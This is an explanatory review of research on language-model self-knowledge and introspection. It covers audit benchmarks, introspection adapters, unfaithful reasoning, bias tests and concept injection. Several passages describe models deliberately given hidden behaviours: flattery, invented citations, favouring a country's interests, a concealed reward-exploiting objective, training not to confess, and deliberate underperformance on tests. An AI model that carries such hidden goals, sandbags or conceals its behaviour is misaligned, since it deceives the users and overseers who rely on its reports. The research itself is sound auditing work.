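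*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used both methods. It is a collection of 56 models for people who develop ways of finding hidden faults. Each is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some were trained on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about imaginary tests in which researchers had observed PRISM-4 behaving that way.

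Both methods changed how the models behaved, unlike verbal instruction in the sugar-factory experiment, but they affected self-description differently. The researchers counted a confession whenever a model mentioned its hidden behaviour in reply to a question that hadn't named it. The models trained on documents all confessed frequently. Most of those trained on demonstrations didn't confess reliably, although some confessed when the researchers wrote the beginning of the answer for them.

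This result supports the taught-rule claim in its literal sense, since the models that had read a description of the behaviour were better at stating it. It does not support the inward-look claim, because the model could have answered by recalling what it had read, as the clinician recalls her lecture. The documents described PRISM-4, and each test began with instructions identifying the model as PRISM-4.

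The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because there were far more documents than demonstrations and the models may have learned more thoroughly from the documents. The low rate of confession after demonstrations also doesn't contradict Betley and colleagues' results, because their lottery question cued the model to think about a particular tendency. A model asked a general question about hidden behaviours has to pick out the relevant one from everything it does. By Newell and Shanks's standard for tests of awareness, such a question provides too few cues.

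Most research with AuditBench uses versions of its models that researchers have further trained not to confess. Tests of these versions can't show what the models would have admitted without that training.

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) had earlier built a model with a hidden objective of exploiting the biases of the system that scored its answers. A later copy was trained on both documents and demonstrations, and also trained not to disclose the objective, so its answers can't show whether documents or demonstrations make a model better at describing itself.

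### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, describe models' untrained awareness of their own behaviour as unreliable and try to improve it through training. They made hundreds of versions of a model, each with a known planted behaviour, such as always recommending the cheapest home or repeatedly mentioning tidal pools. They then trained a single adapter that, when added to any of these versions, made it describe its own behaviour in the first person. Because the same adapter had to work for every version, it couldn't succeed by memorising one answer. They tested it on versions with behaviours not included in its training.

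Without the adapter, Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters each described their planted behaviour less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better than the smallest. With the adapter, the rate was 37.7% for the smallest model and 77.3% for the largest.

The low rates without the adapter seem to conflict with the 100% that Bozoukov and colleagues found for risky choices. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Shenoy and colleagues asked, for example, whether the model had any unusual characteristics, which gave it no hint about what to report. Their largest Qwen3 model was also less than half the size of the one that reported its weights accurately in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, so size may still matter without an adapter.

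Even a single steering vector, the same for every version, more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions in the 14-billion-parameter model. One fixed vector can't contain the right answer for each of many versions, so at least some of the information must already have been in the models. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter draws out knowledge the models already have, though they don't claim it makes them introspect in the strict sense.

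They also gave the adapter to an automated investigator working on the AuditBench models. The investigator made ten guesses about each model's hidden behaviour, and at least one was correct 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. The advantage may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for a tool that has the model continue ordinary text.

The adapter was better at getting models to report their behaviours than the reasons or conditions behind them. In the copy of Marks and colleagues' model, it increased the number of planted behaviours that the model reported from 2 to 16 out of 52, but the model never mentioned the objective that connected them. Other models had been trained to answer harmful requests written in code. With the adapter, most of them sometimes reported that they would comply with harmful requests, but they didn't mention the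 code. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the codes' names had appeared only in users' messages during training, and that models learn to produce only the assistant's messages.

More seriously, models with the adapter often report behaviours they don't have. When the researchers added it to the original model, which had no planted behaviours, many of the behaviours it confessed to came from the adapter's own training. They also tested it on two models that other researchers had trained to deliberately do badly on certain tests. With the adapter, these models claimed some deliberate underperformance in 33% of their answers, but comparable models without that behaviour did so in 15.8% of theirs. The details usually matched the adapter's training examples instead of what the models did.

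These false confessions resemble the stock explanations that Nisbett and Wilson describe in people. The adapter seems to have learned what confessions are usually like as well as how to elicit the right one. When Shenoy and colleagues included models with harmless behaviours in its training, its success rate on AuditBench fell from about 40% to 26%, perhaps because the training had biased it towards harmless answers. An extra round of training that rewarded accurate reports over plausible but wrong ones improved its accuracy but did not solve the problem.

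Shenoy and colleagues also tested whether an adapter could reveal behaviours that were already in the original model when the adapter's training began. They tested two behaviours, one of which was giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. When they planted these behaviours after training the adapter, models reported them 22% and 26% of the time. When the behaviours had been there from the start, the rates were 8% and 10%, compared with zero without an adapter. The adapter had learned to report how each version differed from the original, so it was less effective for behaviours that every version shared. A developer looking for unplanted biases in a finished model faces a similar difficulty, and this experiment tested only behaviours that researchers had planted on purpose.

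## Models asked about tendencies nobody deliberately trained

To study a tendency nobody deliberately trained, researchers have to find and measure the behaviour before they can compare it with the model's self-reports. They also have to decide what counts as a self-report. Suppose a model approves more loans when the applicant belongs to a minority religion. It could leave religion out of its reasoning, answer "no" when asked whether religion made a difference, or wrongly report that it is stricter with religious minorities.

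A model that denies the effect or gets it backwards has said something false about itself, while one that only leaves religion out has given an incomplete account and might still answer a direct question correctly. Many experiments on tendencies nobody deliberately trained have measured omissions or asked for a model's general opinions, so they provide little evidence about denials.

### Influences missing from the reasoning

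In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to questions and checked whether models mentioned them in their chains of thought. One cue was a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. They concluded that a model's chain of thought often doesn't reflect what caused its answer.

Later researchers looked for omitted influences that nobody had inserted as a trick. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search and ran it on seven models from 2025, which decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students. The search works like this:

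1. A language model reads 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and suggests factors that might affect them.
2. For each factor, a model writes two versions of an application, such as one from a man and one from a woman. Another model discards factors whose two versions also differ in other ways. This removed 42% of the suggestions.
3. The model under test decides on both versions of many applications. If the factor has no effect, its decisions should change about equally often in each direction. The search keeps a factor only if the imbalance is too large to be chance.
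4. Another model reads the reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed. If more than 30% of it cites the factor, the search drops that factor.

The loan example used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and the two versions of each application differed by one sentence about religion. In one pair, the model rejected the first version because the applicant's debts were too high for his income, but approved the second because his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 more approvals. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the two versions got different decisions.

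The model may notice the influence more often than this suggests. The reported level of statistical significance implies that the decision changed in roughly 350 pairs, about 220 times in favour of the minority religion and 130 times against it. Some of these changes were probably accidental, since any small change in wording can tip a borderline case. If accidental changes were equally common in both directions, religion would have caused only about 90 of the 350. The reasoning cited religion about 43 times, which is nearly half of that estimate. In many of the changed pairs where the reasoning didn't mention religion, the model may have been right to leave it out.

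The search found 51 unmentioned effects, counting each version of a factor separately for each model. Many overlap. In hiring, for example, six versions of the gender factor passed; some changed pronouns and others changed first names.

| Task | Unmentioned effects | Size in percentage points | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 23 | 2.7 to 5.1 | Women, candidates with Black-sounding names, Spanish speakers |
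| Loans | 17 | 1.5 to 6.0 | Women, ethnic and religious minorities, fluent English speakers, formal writers |
| University admissions | 11 | 2.6 to 6.0 | Women, ethnic minorities |

These counts don't show how often models omit an influence, because the search discards every influence that a model mentions often enough. Many other factors, such as how close a candidate lived to the job, changed decisions and also appeared in the reasoning. The search can also miss biases that the first model doesn't suggest.

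The search also discards some of the cases most informative about self-knowledge. If a model writes that a factor is irrelevant, Arcuschin and colleagues count this as mentioning it. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, brought up one racial factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and in loan decisions it sometimes described such details as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If race did affect one of those decisions, the model's denial was false, which is a worse failure than an omission. The search would still have dropped the case because the reasoning mentioned race.

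Training a model to reason at length didn't clearly help it mention its biases. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a similar model that had no such training. They found the same number of unmentioned biases in each model's loan decisions, although the biases were different. These results may not hold for newer reasoning models.

### Which influences models mention

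Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied whether models leave some kinds of influence out of their reasoning more often than others. They showed models a picture and asked which of two objects was closer to the camera. Each question came in two versions, with a cue pointing to the right answer in one and the wrong answer in the other. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint or asterisks around an option, and others were in the picture, such as a thicker box around one object. When a model's answer followed the cue, the researchers had GPT-4.1 judge whether the reasoning relied on the cue, mentioned it but set it aside, or never mentioned it.

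Reasoning models that had learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers mentioned the cues far more often than other models, which almost never did. These reasoning models often acknowledged a hint, but they mentioned the asterisks less often, and hardly ever the thickness of a box or whether an object was on the left or right. In a similar test without pictures, reasoning models rarely mentioned that the correct answer had always come first in the examples.

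The same contrast appeared in tests on two sets of photographs, where the models had picked up the influences in training. In one set, models had to say whether a bird was a waterbird or a land bird, and the background could mislead them. All the models acknowledged using the background in a significant share of cases. In the other, they had to say whether a celebrity was blond, and they made more mistakes with blond men and non-blond women. None of them said they had used gender to judge hair colour, though many mentioned gender.

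Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention an influence when it seems reasonable to rely on it. For example, a lake is fair evidence that a bird is a waterbird, but being a woman is a poor reason to call someone blond. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people report a cause when it is plausible. Balasubramanian and colleagues offer their explanation only as a hypothesis, and their examples also differ in other ways. For instance, a hint is easier to notice than a slightly thicker line.

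They also found that a model sometimes reasons correctly towards one answer and then abruptly gives the other, without explaining why. A reader could take this as a sign that something unmentioned had affected the answer, even without knowing what it was. These switches were less common for the visual cues, which were also the ones the reasoning usually left out.

Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, instead measured whether the reasoning itself contained stereotypes. They gave five openly available models questions such as who had committed a crime, often without enough information to answer. A model might write that people from one group are violent, or write nothing objectionable and still choose the person from that group. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6, so one accounted for less than 36%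 of the variation in the other.

Some of the mismatch may come from measurement error, because Rajwal and colleagues used another language model to judge which reasoning was biased. The reasoning does have some effect on the answers, since all five models gave less biased answers when they were supplied with unbiased reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson's human subjects also showed biases that didn't appear in their own accounts, although Rajwal and colleagues describe the mismatch as a difference between models and humans.

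### Association tests and stated opinions

A different line of research compares a model's associations with the opinions it expresses. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted the Implicit Association Test by replacing response times with word choices. They gave a model two labels, such as "girl" and "boy", and a shuffled list of words, and told it to write one of the labels after each word. The score is:

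bias = share of the first label's words that fit the stereotype + share of the second label's words that fit it − 1

A score of 1 means that every word went to the stereotyped label, and 0 means no overall bias. In one typical response, OpenAI's GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl" and seven to "boy". Five of the "girl" subjects were arts or humanities, and five of the "boy" subjects were sciences or mathematics, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43.

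Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models. Yet GPT-4 had shown little or no bias on three standard tests. One of these tests asks questions that can't be answered from the information given, and GPT-4 correctly labeled them unanswerable 98% of the time.

In the human test, researchers infer a person's associations from her speed, whereas in the word task the model writes "boy" next to "engineering". The result is also hard to interpret for some words. GPT-4 put "black" after all eight negative words and "white" after all eight positive ones, but English has many phrases in which black stands for something bad, such as "black mood". The effect was smaller when the researchers used African names, which fits the idea that some of it came from the colour words.

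Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, measured six models' associations and opinions about the same stereotypes. To measure associations, they asked each model to choose names from a list to complete a sentence linking one person with something good and another with something bad. To measure opinions, they filled in the groups and asked how strongly the model agreed with the sentence. A model might choose a White name for "good" and a Black name for "bad", but disagree with a sentence that linked the two races with "good" and "bad" in the same way. All six models showed strong stereotypes in the first task and mild ones in the second.

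The researchers then compared versions of Meta's Llama models. Larger models, and models trained on more text, agreed with fewer stereotypes but showed stronger associations. Alignment training, which teaches a model to give answers people approve of, greatly reduced agreement but had little effect on the associations.

In the second task, which Zhao and colleagues describe as self-reflection, a model that disagrees with a stereotype is stating an opinion about groups of people rather than describing its own word choices. In the human studies by Hahn and colleagues, people's predictions were a much better guide to their test scores than their stated feelings were. The equivalent for a model would be to predict which names it will put where. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues asked for such a prediction, so their results show that opinions and associations differ, but not whether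 a model knows about its associations.

### Stated traits and actual choices

Other researchers compare what a model says it favours with what it chooses. The result depends heavily on the question. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked commercial models 23 general questions and then gave them specific choices. For example, they asked whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. Then they told the model it was Peter, who earns $80,000, and asked it to choose between an attractive woman and a richer one.

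The answers often didn't match. For GPT-4.1, the share of answers favouring a given principle differed by an average of 37 percentage points between the general questions and the specific choices. But the first question about partners concerns people in general, so a model could answer it correctly and then choose differently as Peter. Another question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and a later scenario involved sacrificing two. Someone can reasonably approve of the first and object to the second. Gu and colleagues show that small changes in a scenario can change a model's choice, but they don't show that the model misdescribes itself.

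Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the statements to the behaviour much more closely. They rewrote items from personality questionnaires as statements about giving advice, such as a recommendation to consider the other person's view when upset. Twenty-five models rated their agreement with each statement and gave advice in more than 2,200 situations based on the same statements. Human reviewers checked that each situation tested the statement it was based on.

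In one situation, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Everyone who judged it preferred waiting, but Grok 4 said to book. The researchers left situations like this out of the comparison with the ratings and used only those on which people disagreed, because a model can have a general tendency and still make an exception when one answer is clearly better.

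Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. For all four traits, the models that rated themselves higher often weren't the ones whose advice showed more of the trait.

This is closer to a wrong self-report than anything in the studies of omitted influences, although "I recommend thinking before acting" can also express an ideal. The figures for impulsiveness are hard to compare directly because a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular share of impulsive advice, and a person who believes in thinking before acting might still choose the impulsive option when it is tempting. Comparing rankings avoids this problem because it only tests whether models with higher ratings behave more impulsively than models with lower ones. But if most models rate themselves similarly, the small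 differences between them may be too unreliable to predict anything.

Some tendencies that nobody deliberately trained are strong enough to make good tests of self-report. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. Models were more likely to pick the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. The researchers argue that training goals don't easily explain many of these preferences. In some models, the choice also depended heavily on which option came first, much as the shoppers' choice of stockings depended on position.

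The researchers measured only the models' behaviour and didn't ask them to describe these preferences. It would be easy to ask a model whether it prefers shorter tasks or the first option on a list, and compare its answer with its choices. The researchers do cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues in which models stated almost identical values but often behaved in ways that didn't match them.

### Telling a model that it made the opposite choice

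Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the choice-blindness experiments to fifteen models. Each model read two chatbot responses, chose the better one and explained why. The next message took one of three forms:

- In the swap condition, it calmly said that the model had preferred the other response and asked what made that one better.
- In the pressure condition, it didn't misstate the choice but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider.
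- In the control condition, it used the calm wording and named the response the model had really chosen.

Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. In a preliminary test, one model chose response B and called A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred A, it praised A for being focused and clear.

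The models' first answers remained in the conversation, so a model could catch the false statement by rereading its answer. A shopper who receives the wrong jam has no written record. A model that passes this test has checked the text correctly but hasn't shown that it knows why it made the choice.

Wu therefore ran another version in which the first answer was only a label, such as "B", with no explanation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. Wu emphasises this kind of increase in the summary, but acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models and fell in one. Six models still caught nearly every false statement. The label also remained in view, so a model could still pass the test using only the text in front of it.

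The models also tended to give way when someone disagreed with their choice. In the thirteen models for which this condition ran correctly, the median rate of switching to the other response was 91.4%. Models that almost always corrected a false statement about their choice usually abandoned that choice when challenged. Some of the acceptance in the swap condition could therefore be compliance, as when a person notices the wrong photograph but is too polite to object.

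Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their preference was weak. But he didn't measure strength directly; he called a preference strong if the model had chosen the response that human raters preferred and weak if it hadn't. A model could be confident in an unpopular choice, so this is only indirect evidence that uncertainty makes models easier to mislead.

### Other explanations for the gap

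A model may have information about itself even when its statements don't match its behaviour. Developers train chatbots to reject stereotypes, so a model asked about race may give the answer it learned to give, like the clinician who still recites the textbook rule after her practice has drifted from it. The finding that alignment training changed models' opinions but not their associations supports this explanation. The explanation is weaker for the thickness of a box or the order of the options, because developers have little reason to train models not to mention those.

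Researchers could test the explanation by comparing two influences of equal strength, one sensitive and one trivial. If a model reported the effect of an applicant's writing style but denied the effect of religion, training on how to discuss religion would be a likely reason. If it missed both, the problem would probably be more general.

Vague questions could also produce a mismatch. In its chain of thought, a model may mention only what it would use to justify the decision to a reader. It would be fairer to ask a direct question, such as which of two applications the model would approve more often if they differed only in the applicant's religion. But a direct question also suggests an answer. The researcher would also need to ask about factors that had no effect, because a model that said yes to everything would get the real influences right by accident.

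Finally, many unplanted tendencies are much weaker than planted ones. A model trained to take risks may do so nearly every time, while the sentence about religion changed loan approval rates by 3.7 percentage points, so a model that said religion didn't affect a particular loan decision would usually be right. If models describe planted tendencies better, this could be because those tendencies are stronger rather than because someone planted them.

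Weakness can't explain every failure, though. The models that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time on average, even in situations where human opinion was evenly divided, yet their ratings of themselves predicted their advice poorly. A model can be consistent within each situation and still be impulsive about travel and cautious about money. It would then have no single level of impulsiveness to report, and might answer more accurately if asked about specific situations.

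Models can report some unplanted tendencies more easily than others. Plunkett and colleagues' models described unplanted attribute weights with moderate accuracy even before the researchers trained them to report weights, and more accurately afterwards. A preference for cheap cereal is a familiar reason for a choice and can have a large effect on it, whereas a sentence about religion has only a small effect on a loan decision, and lenders aren't supposed to consider it. Comparing the two can't show whether strength, plausibility or training on sensitive topics makes one easier to report, because they differ in all three.

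## Tests of whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

A model could correctly report a preference for cheap cereal by common sense alone, so researchers need to compare its reports with an observer's predictions, as they do with people's. A second model can act as the observer, and researchers can train it on thousands of examples of the first model's behaviour, which gives it far more outside evidence than the human observers had.

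### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict their own answers. For example, a model saw the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and had to predict the second letter of the country it would name next. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it for the next country. If it answered "Togo", the correct prediction was "o". In other tests, models had to predict whether they would continue a series with an even number, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning first.

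Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on kinds of task that were not in the training examples.

| Model whose answers they predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the observer |
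|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage held in both directions, so one model being better at the task can't fully explain it. More data didn't remove it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour, without training it further to predict that behaviour. On questions it now answered differently, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting its old behaviour.

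The researchers suggest that the models simulate their own answers. If a model is asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", it could work out internally that the word would be "Fuji" and then report the "u". This would explain why the models failed on longer answers. For instance, when they predicted the name of the main character in a story they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common name, perhaps because a whole story is too much to work out before writing the first word.

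By simulating a decision, a model can predict what it would do without learning why. A shopper who imagines the row of stockings might correctly predict that she would take the right-hand pair and still believe she would choose it for its knit. In principle, a model could discover a cause by simulating its decision on a loan application with and without the sentence about religion. But religion had such a small effect that the model would have to simulate a great many applications to notice it.

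Binder and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model knows what influences it by asking models whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. These questions are the most like those in the human studies, and on them Llama had no advantage over its observer.

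### Judgments about language

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for self-knowledge in 21 openly available models without training them to report it. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, which researchers can read directly. In one experiment, the team measured which of two sentences a model was more likely to produce, then asked it which was better English. In a second, they compared the model's probabilities for two possible next words with its answer about which word fitted better.

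If a model draws on its own probabilities when it answers, its answers should fit those probabilities better than they fit another model's. But this could also happen without introspection, because a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. Song and colleagues therefore included very similar models, such as copies of one model trained from different random starting points, and tested whether a model's answers fitted its own probabilities better than similarity alone would predict.

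The first experiment showed no advantage for a model over an observer in knowing the model itself. Models usually favored the grammatical sentence, both when asked directly and when measured by the probabilities they assigned. But the strength of a model's stated preferences correlated only weakly with its probabilities, at 0.25 or less. The second experiment also showed no advantage, even on random strings of words where no answer was correct.

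The statistical test can miss introspection. Suppose a model's answers are a noisy reading of its own probabilities, and correlate with them at 0.2. If the noise is unrelated to a second model's probabilities, and the two models' probabilities correlate at 0.5, the answers will correlate with the second model's probabilities at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The match falls in proportion to the similarity between the models, so the first model's match with itself is no higher than the trend predicts, even though it is introspecting. However, its answers should still match its own probabilities better than those of less similar models in its family, and Song and colleagues found no significant difference in that comparison either.

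Their results conflict with those of Binder and colleagues less than they seem to. Binder's models also predicted themselves poorly before training, so self-prediction may be a skill that models can learn but don't normally have. The questions also differed, since Binder and colleagues asked what the model itself would do, while Song and colleagues asked about English. A model could answer a question about English from grammar texts in its training data without using its own probabilities, just as a person might recite a rule from school that she breaks when she talks.

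The test is also stricter when the observer is similar to the model being tested. GPT-4o is very different from Llama, so it has to learn Llama's behaviour from examples. A near-twin of Llama could work out its own answer and assume that Llama would give the same one. If the twin then did as well as Llama, Llama might still be using its internal states, because the twin would be using its own very similar ones.

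### Putting a concept into the network

Another kind of experiment alters a model's internal activity and checks whether the model can report the change. Experimenters can't place a particular thought directly in someone's brain and ask about it, so this test has no close human equivalent. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic calls the method concept injection. It works like this:

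1. The researcher records the network's activity after a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracts its average activity for other words. The result is a list of numbers that represents bread.
2. He tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. On some trials, he multiplies the bread pattern by a chosen strength and adds it to the activity in one layer while the model reads the question and answers. On control trials, he adds nothing.
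4. Another model judges the answers. An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent, names the right concept and reports an injected thought before naming it.

The order in the last step matters because a model that first wrote "bread" could discover the injection by reading its own answer. Lindsey's criteria for introspection rule this out, along with several other ways of being right:

- Accuracy: the model's description of its internal state is true.
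- Grounding: the description depends on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a neural network because its developers trained it to say so is accurate, but its answer isn't grounded.
- Internality: the model doesn't work out the state from its own earlier output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before describing it. If an injection makes "love" the most likely next word, a model might finish the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything about itself.

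Asking a model whether it detects an injected thought tests the last criterion indirectly. The bread pattern might make a model say "bread", but it has no obvious connection to the answer "yes, I detect an injected thought". Lindsey acknowledges that he didn't directly observe the representation that criterion requires.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most successful models, met the conditions for success on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported an injected thought in 100 control trials, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

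At low strengths, the model often missed the injection. At high strengths, the concept could dominate the response, so that after an injection of "dust" the model reported a faint speck of dust. In one trial with "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean was calm. Even when it succeeded, it often described how the thought felt, details that Lindsey warns may be confabulated.

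Telling the model that injection was possible made a large difference. When Lindsey left this out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

In an experiment that resembles choice blindness, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a model's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intentional if he had also injected the activity pattern for "bread" before that point in the text. The model was therefore relying partly on its earlier internal activity, which Wu's swaps couldn't show because those models could reread their answers. But the injection also led the model to claim an intention that came from the experimenter.

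### Detecting a disturbance or just saying yes

Injecting a concept might simply make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answered "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Victor Godet did find this effect in a smaller model, Mistral-22B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports his finding that injection affected the model's answer to whether 1 + 1 = 3 about as much as its answer to whether it had detected an injection.

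Researchers can avoid the problem by asking the model where an injection is. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, showed models ten labelled words and added a concept pattern to the activity at one of them, or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". A general push towards "yes" wouldn't help it choose among the ten labels, and a random choice of label would be right 10% of the time.

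| Model | Correct location after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These averages cover six ways of labelling the words, and the results depended heavily on which labels were used. With digits in a random order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time. The researchers also used the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the table overstates how well the models would do with an arbitrary concept. When Zou and colleagues replaced the concepts with random patterns of the same size, the models located them less often than chance, so they weren't just responding to the size of the disturbance.

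The researchers also traced how the models produced their answers. One group of components affected whether a model reported any location, and one or two components in a later layer affected which location it reported. In one test, the researchers gave the first group the activity it had during an injection at word A, and gave the later components the activity they had during an injection at word B. The model named word B in about 38% to 40% of trials and word A in 3% to 5%.

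Macar and colleagues found a similar division of labour in Gemma 3 27B when it answered in its own words. By default, a set of components they call gates pushes the model towards "no". Very many other components each respond to a particular kind of unusual activity. When an injection activates enough of them, they suppress the gates and the model can answer "yes". Naming the concept depends largely on different components in later layers, so a model can detect that something is wrong and still make up what it is. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that models often do this.

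The ability seems to come from later training. Before that training, Gemma reported detecting a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, whose developers released copies from each stage of training, accurate detection was still missing after the model had learned to imitate good answers, and appeared when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

Training can also hide a model's ability to detect injections. Macar and colleagues suspected that models trained to refuse some requests also learn to deny having thoughts. When they removed the internal pattern associated with refusal from Gemma, the share of injections it detected rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. Refusal training might affect answers to questions about biases in the same way.

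*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight openly available models with up to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered different parts of their networks while they worked on ordinary test questions, and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The models' internal activity contained information about the change that they could have reported. In the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the change, a simple statistical classifier detected it from this activity with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model he had fine-tuned to report such changes classified all 200 test trials correctly. Another model always gave the same answer about whether something had changed, but was noticeably less confident when something had.

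Ferrara's result doesn't directly contradict the positive ones. Macar and colleagues chose the layer and strength at which Gemma 3 27B did best, and Zou and colleagues also selected the easiest concepts for each model. Together, the experiments suggest that some models can report some changes under favourable conditions, and that a model may contain information about its own state that it can't put into words.

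Researchers also disagree about whether a successful report is introspection. Singh and colleagues argue that the models may be using a general ability to notice anomalies, because the models can't reliably tell a change to their internal activity from a change to the text they are reading. Lindsey found, however, that models could copy a sentence correctly and, when asked separately, name a concept injected while they read it. Zou and colleagues count noticing an internal anomaly as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria.

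### How a model explains its mental arithmetic

Researchers can also trace how a model reaches an answer, without altering its activity, and compare this with the model's own explanation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which Claude added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path in the network estimated the total, while another worked out its last digit. If the first path puts the total in the nineties and the second finds that it ends in 5, the answer must be 95.

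When someone asked Claude how it had solved an addition problem, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written. It had to learn to do the sums without those explanations, and found its own method.

Claude's explanation resembles that of a clinician who recites the textbook rule after her practice has drifted from it. Both explanations come from what others have said about how to do the task. But the clinician probably followed her rule at first, while Claude may never have used carrying to add numbers without writing out the steps. An observer control would expose the problem, because anyone who had been to school could have given Claude's explanation without knowing anything about Claude.

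The case also complicates the claim that people and models accurately report rules they were taught. Claude stated the rule for addition correctly but had used a different method to add. A model taught a rule in words can therefore still misreport how it reached an answer if it didn't use that rule.

Ericsson and Simon's objections to the 1977 questions apply here too. "How did you do that?" can sound like a request for a method the questioner could use, and "I carried the 1" is a good answer to that request. The evidence about the method the model actually used is also indirect. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a simplified replacement for the network, then tested their conclusions by altering the original network. They got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

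### From a passing state to a lasting tendency

An injected concept is present in the network's activity while the model answers questions about it, whereas a lasting tendency is stored in the weights and may not affect that activity until the right situation comes up. When a developer asks a model whether it treats religious minorities differently in loan decisions, the model isn't deciding on a loan, so its current activity may contain nothing to detect. It would then have to recall a description of its behaviour, simulate some decisions or guess.

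An injection also stands out because it doesn't belong in the context. The components that Macar and colleagues found respond to unusual activity, but if a model has always favoured certain applicants, the activity behind that preference is normal. The introspection adapters had a similar limitation, since they were much worse at revealing behaviours that every version of a model shared.

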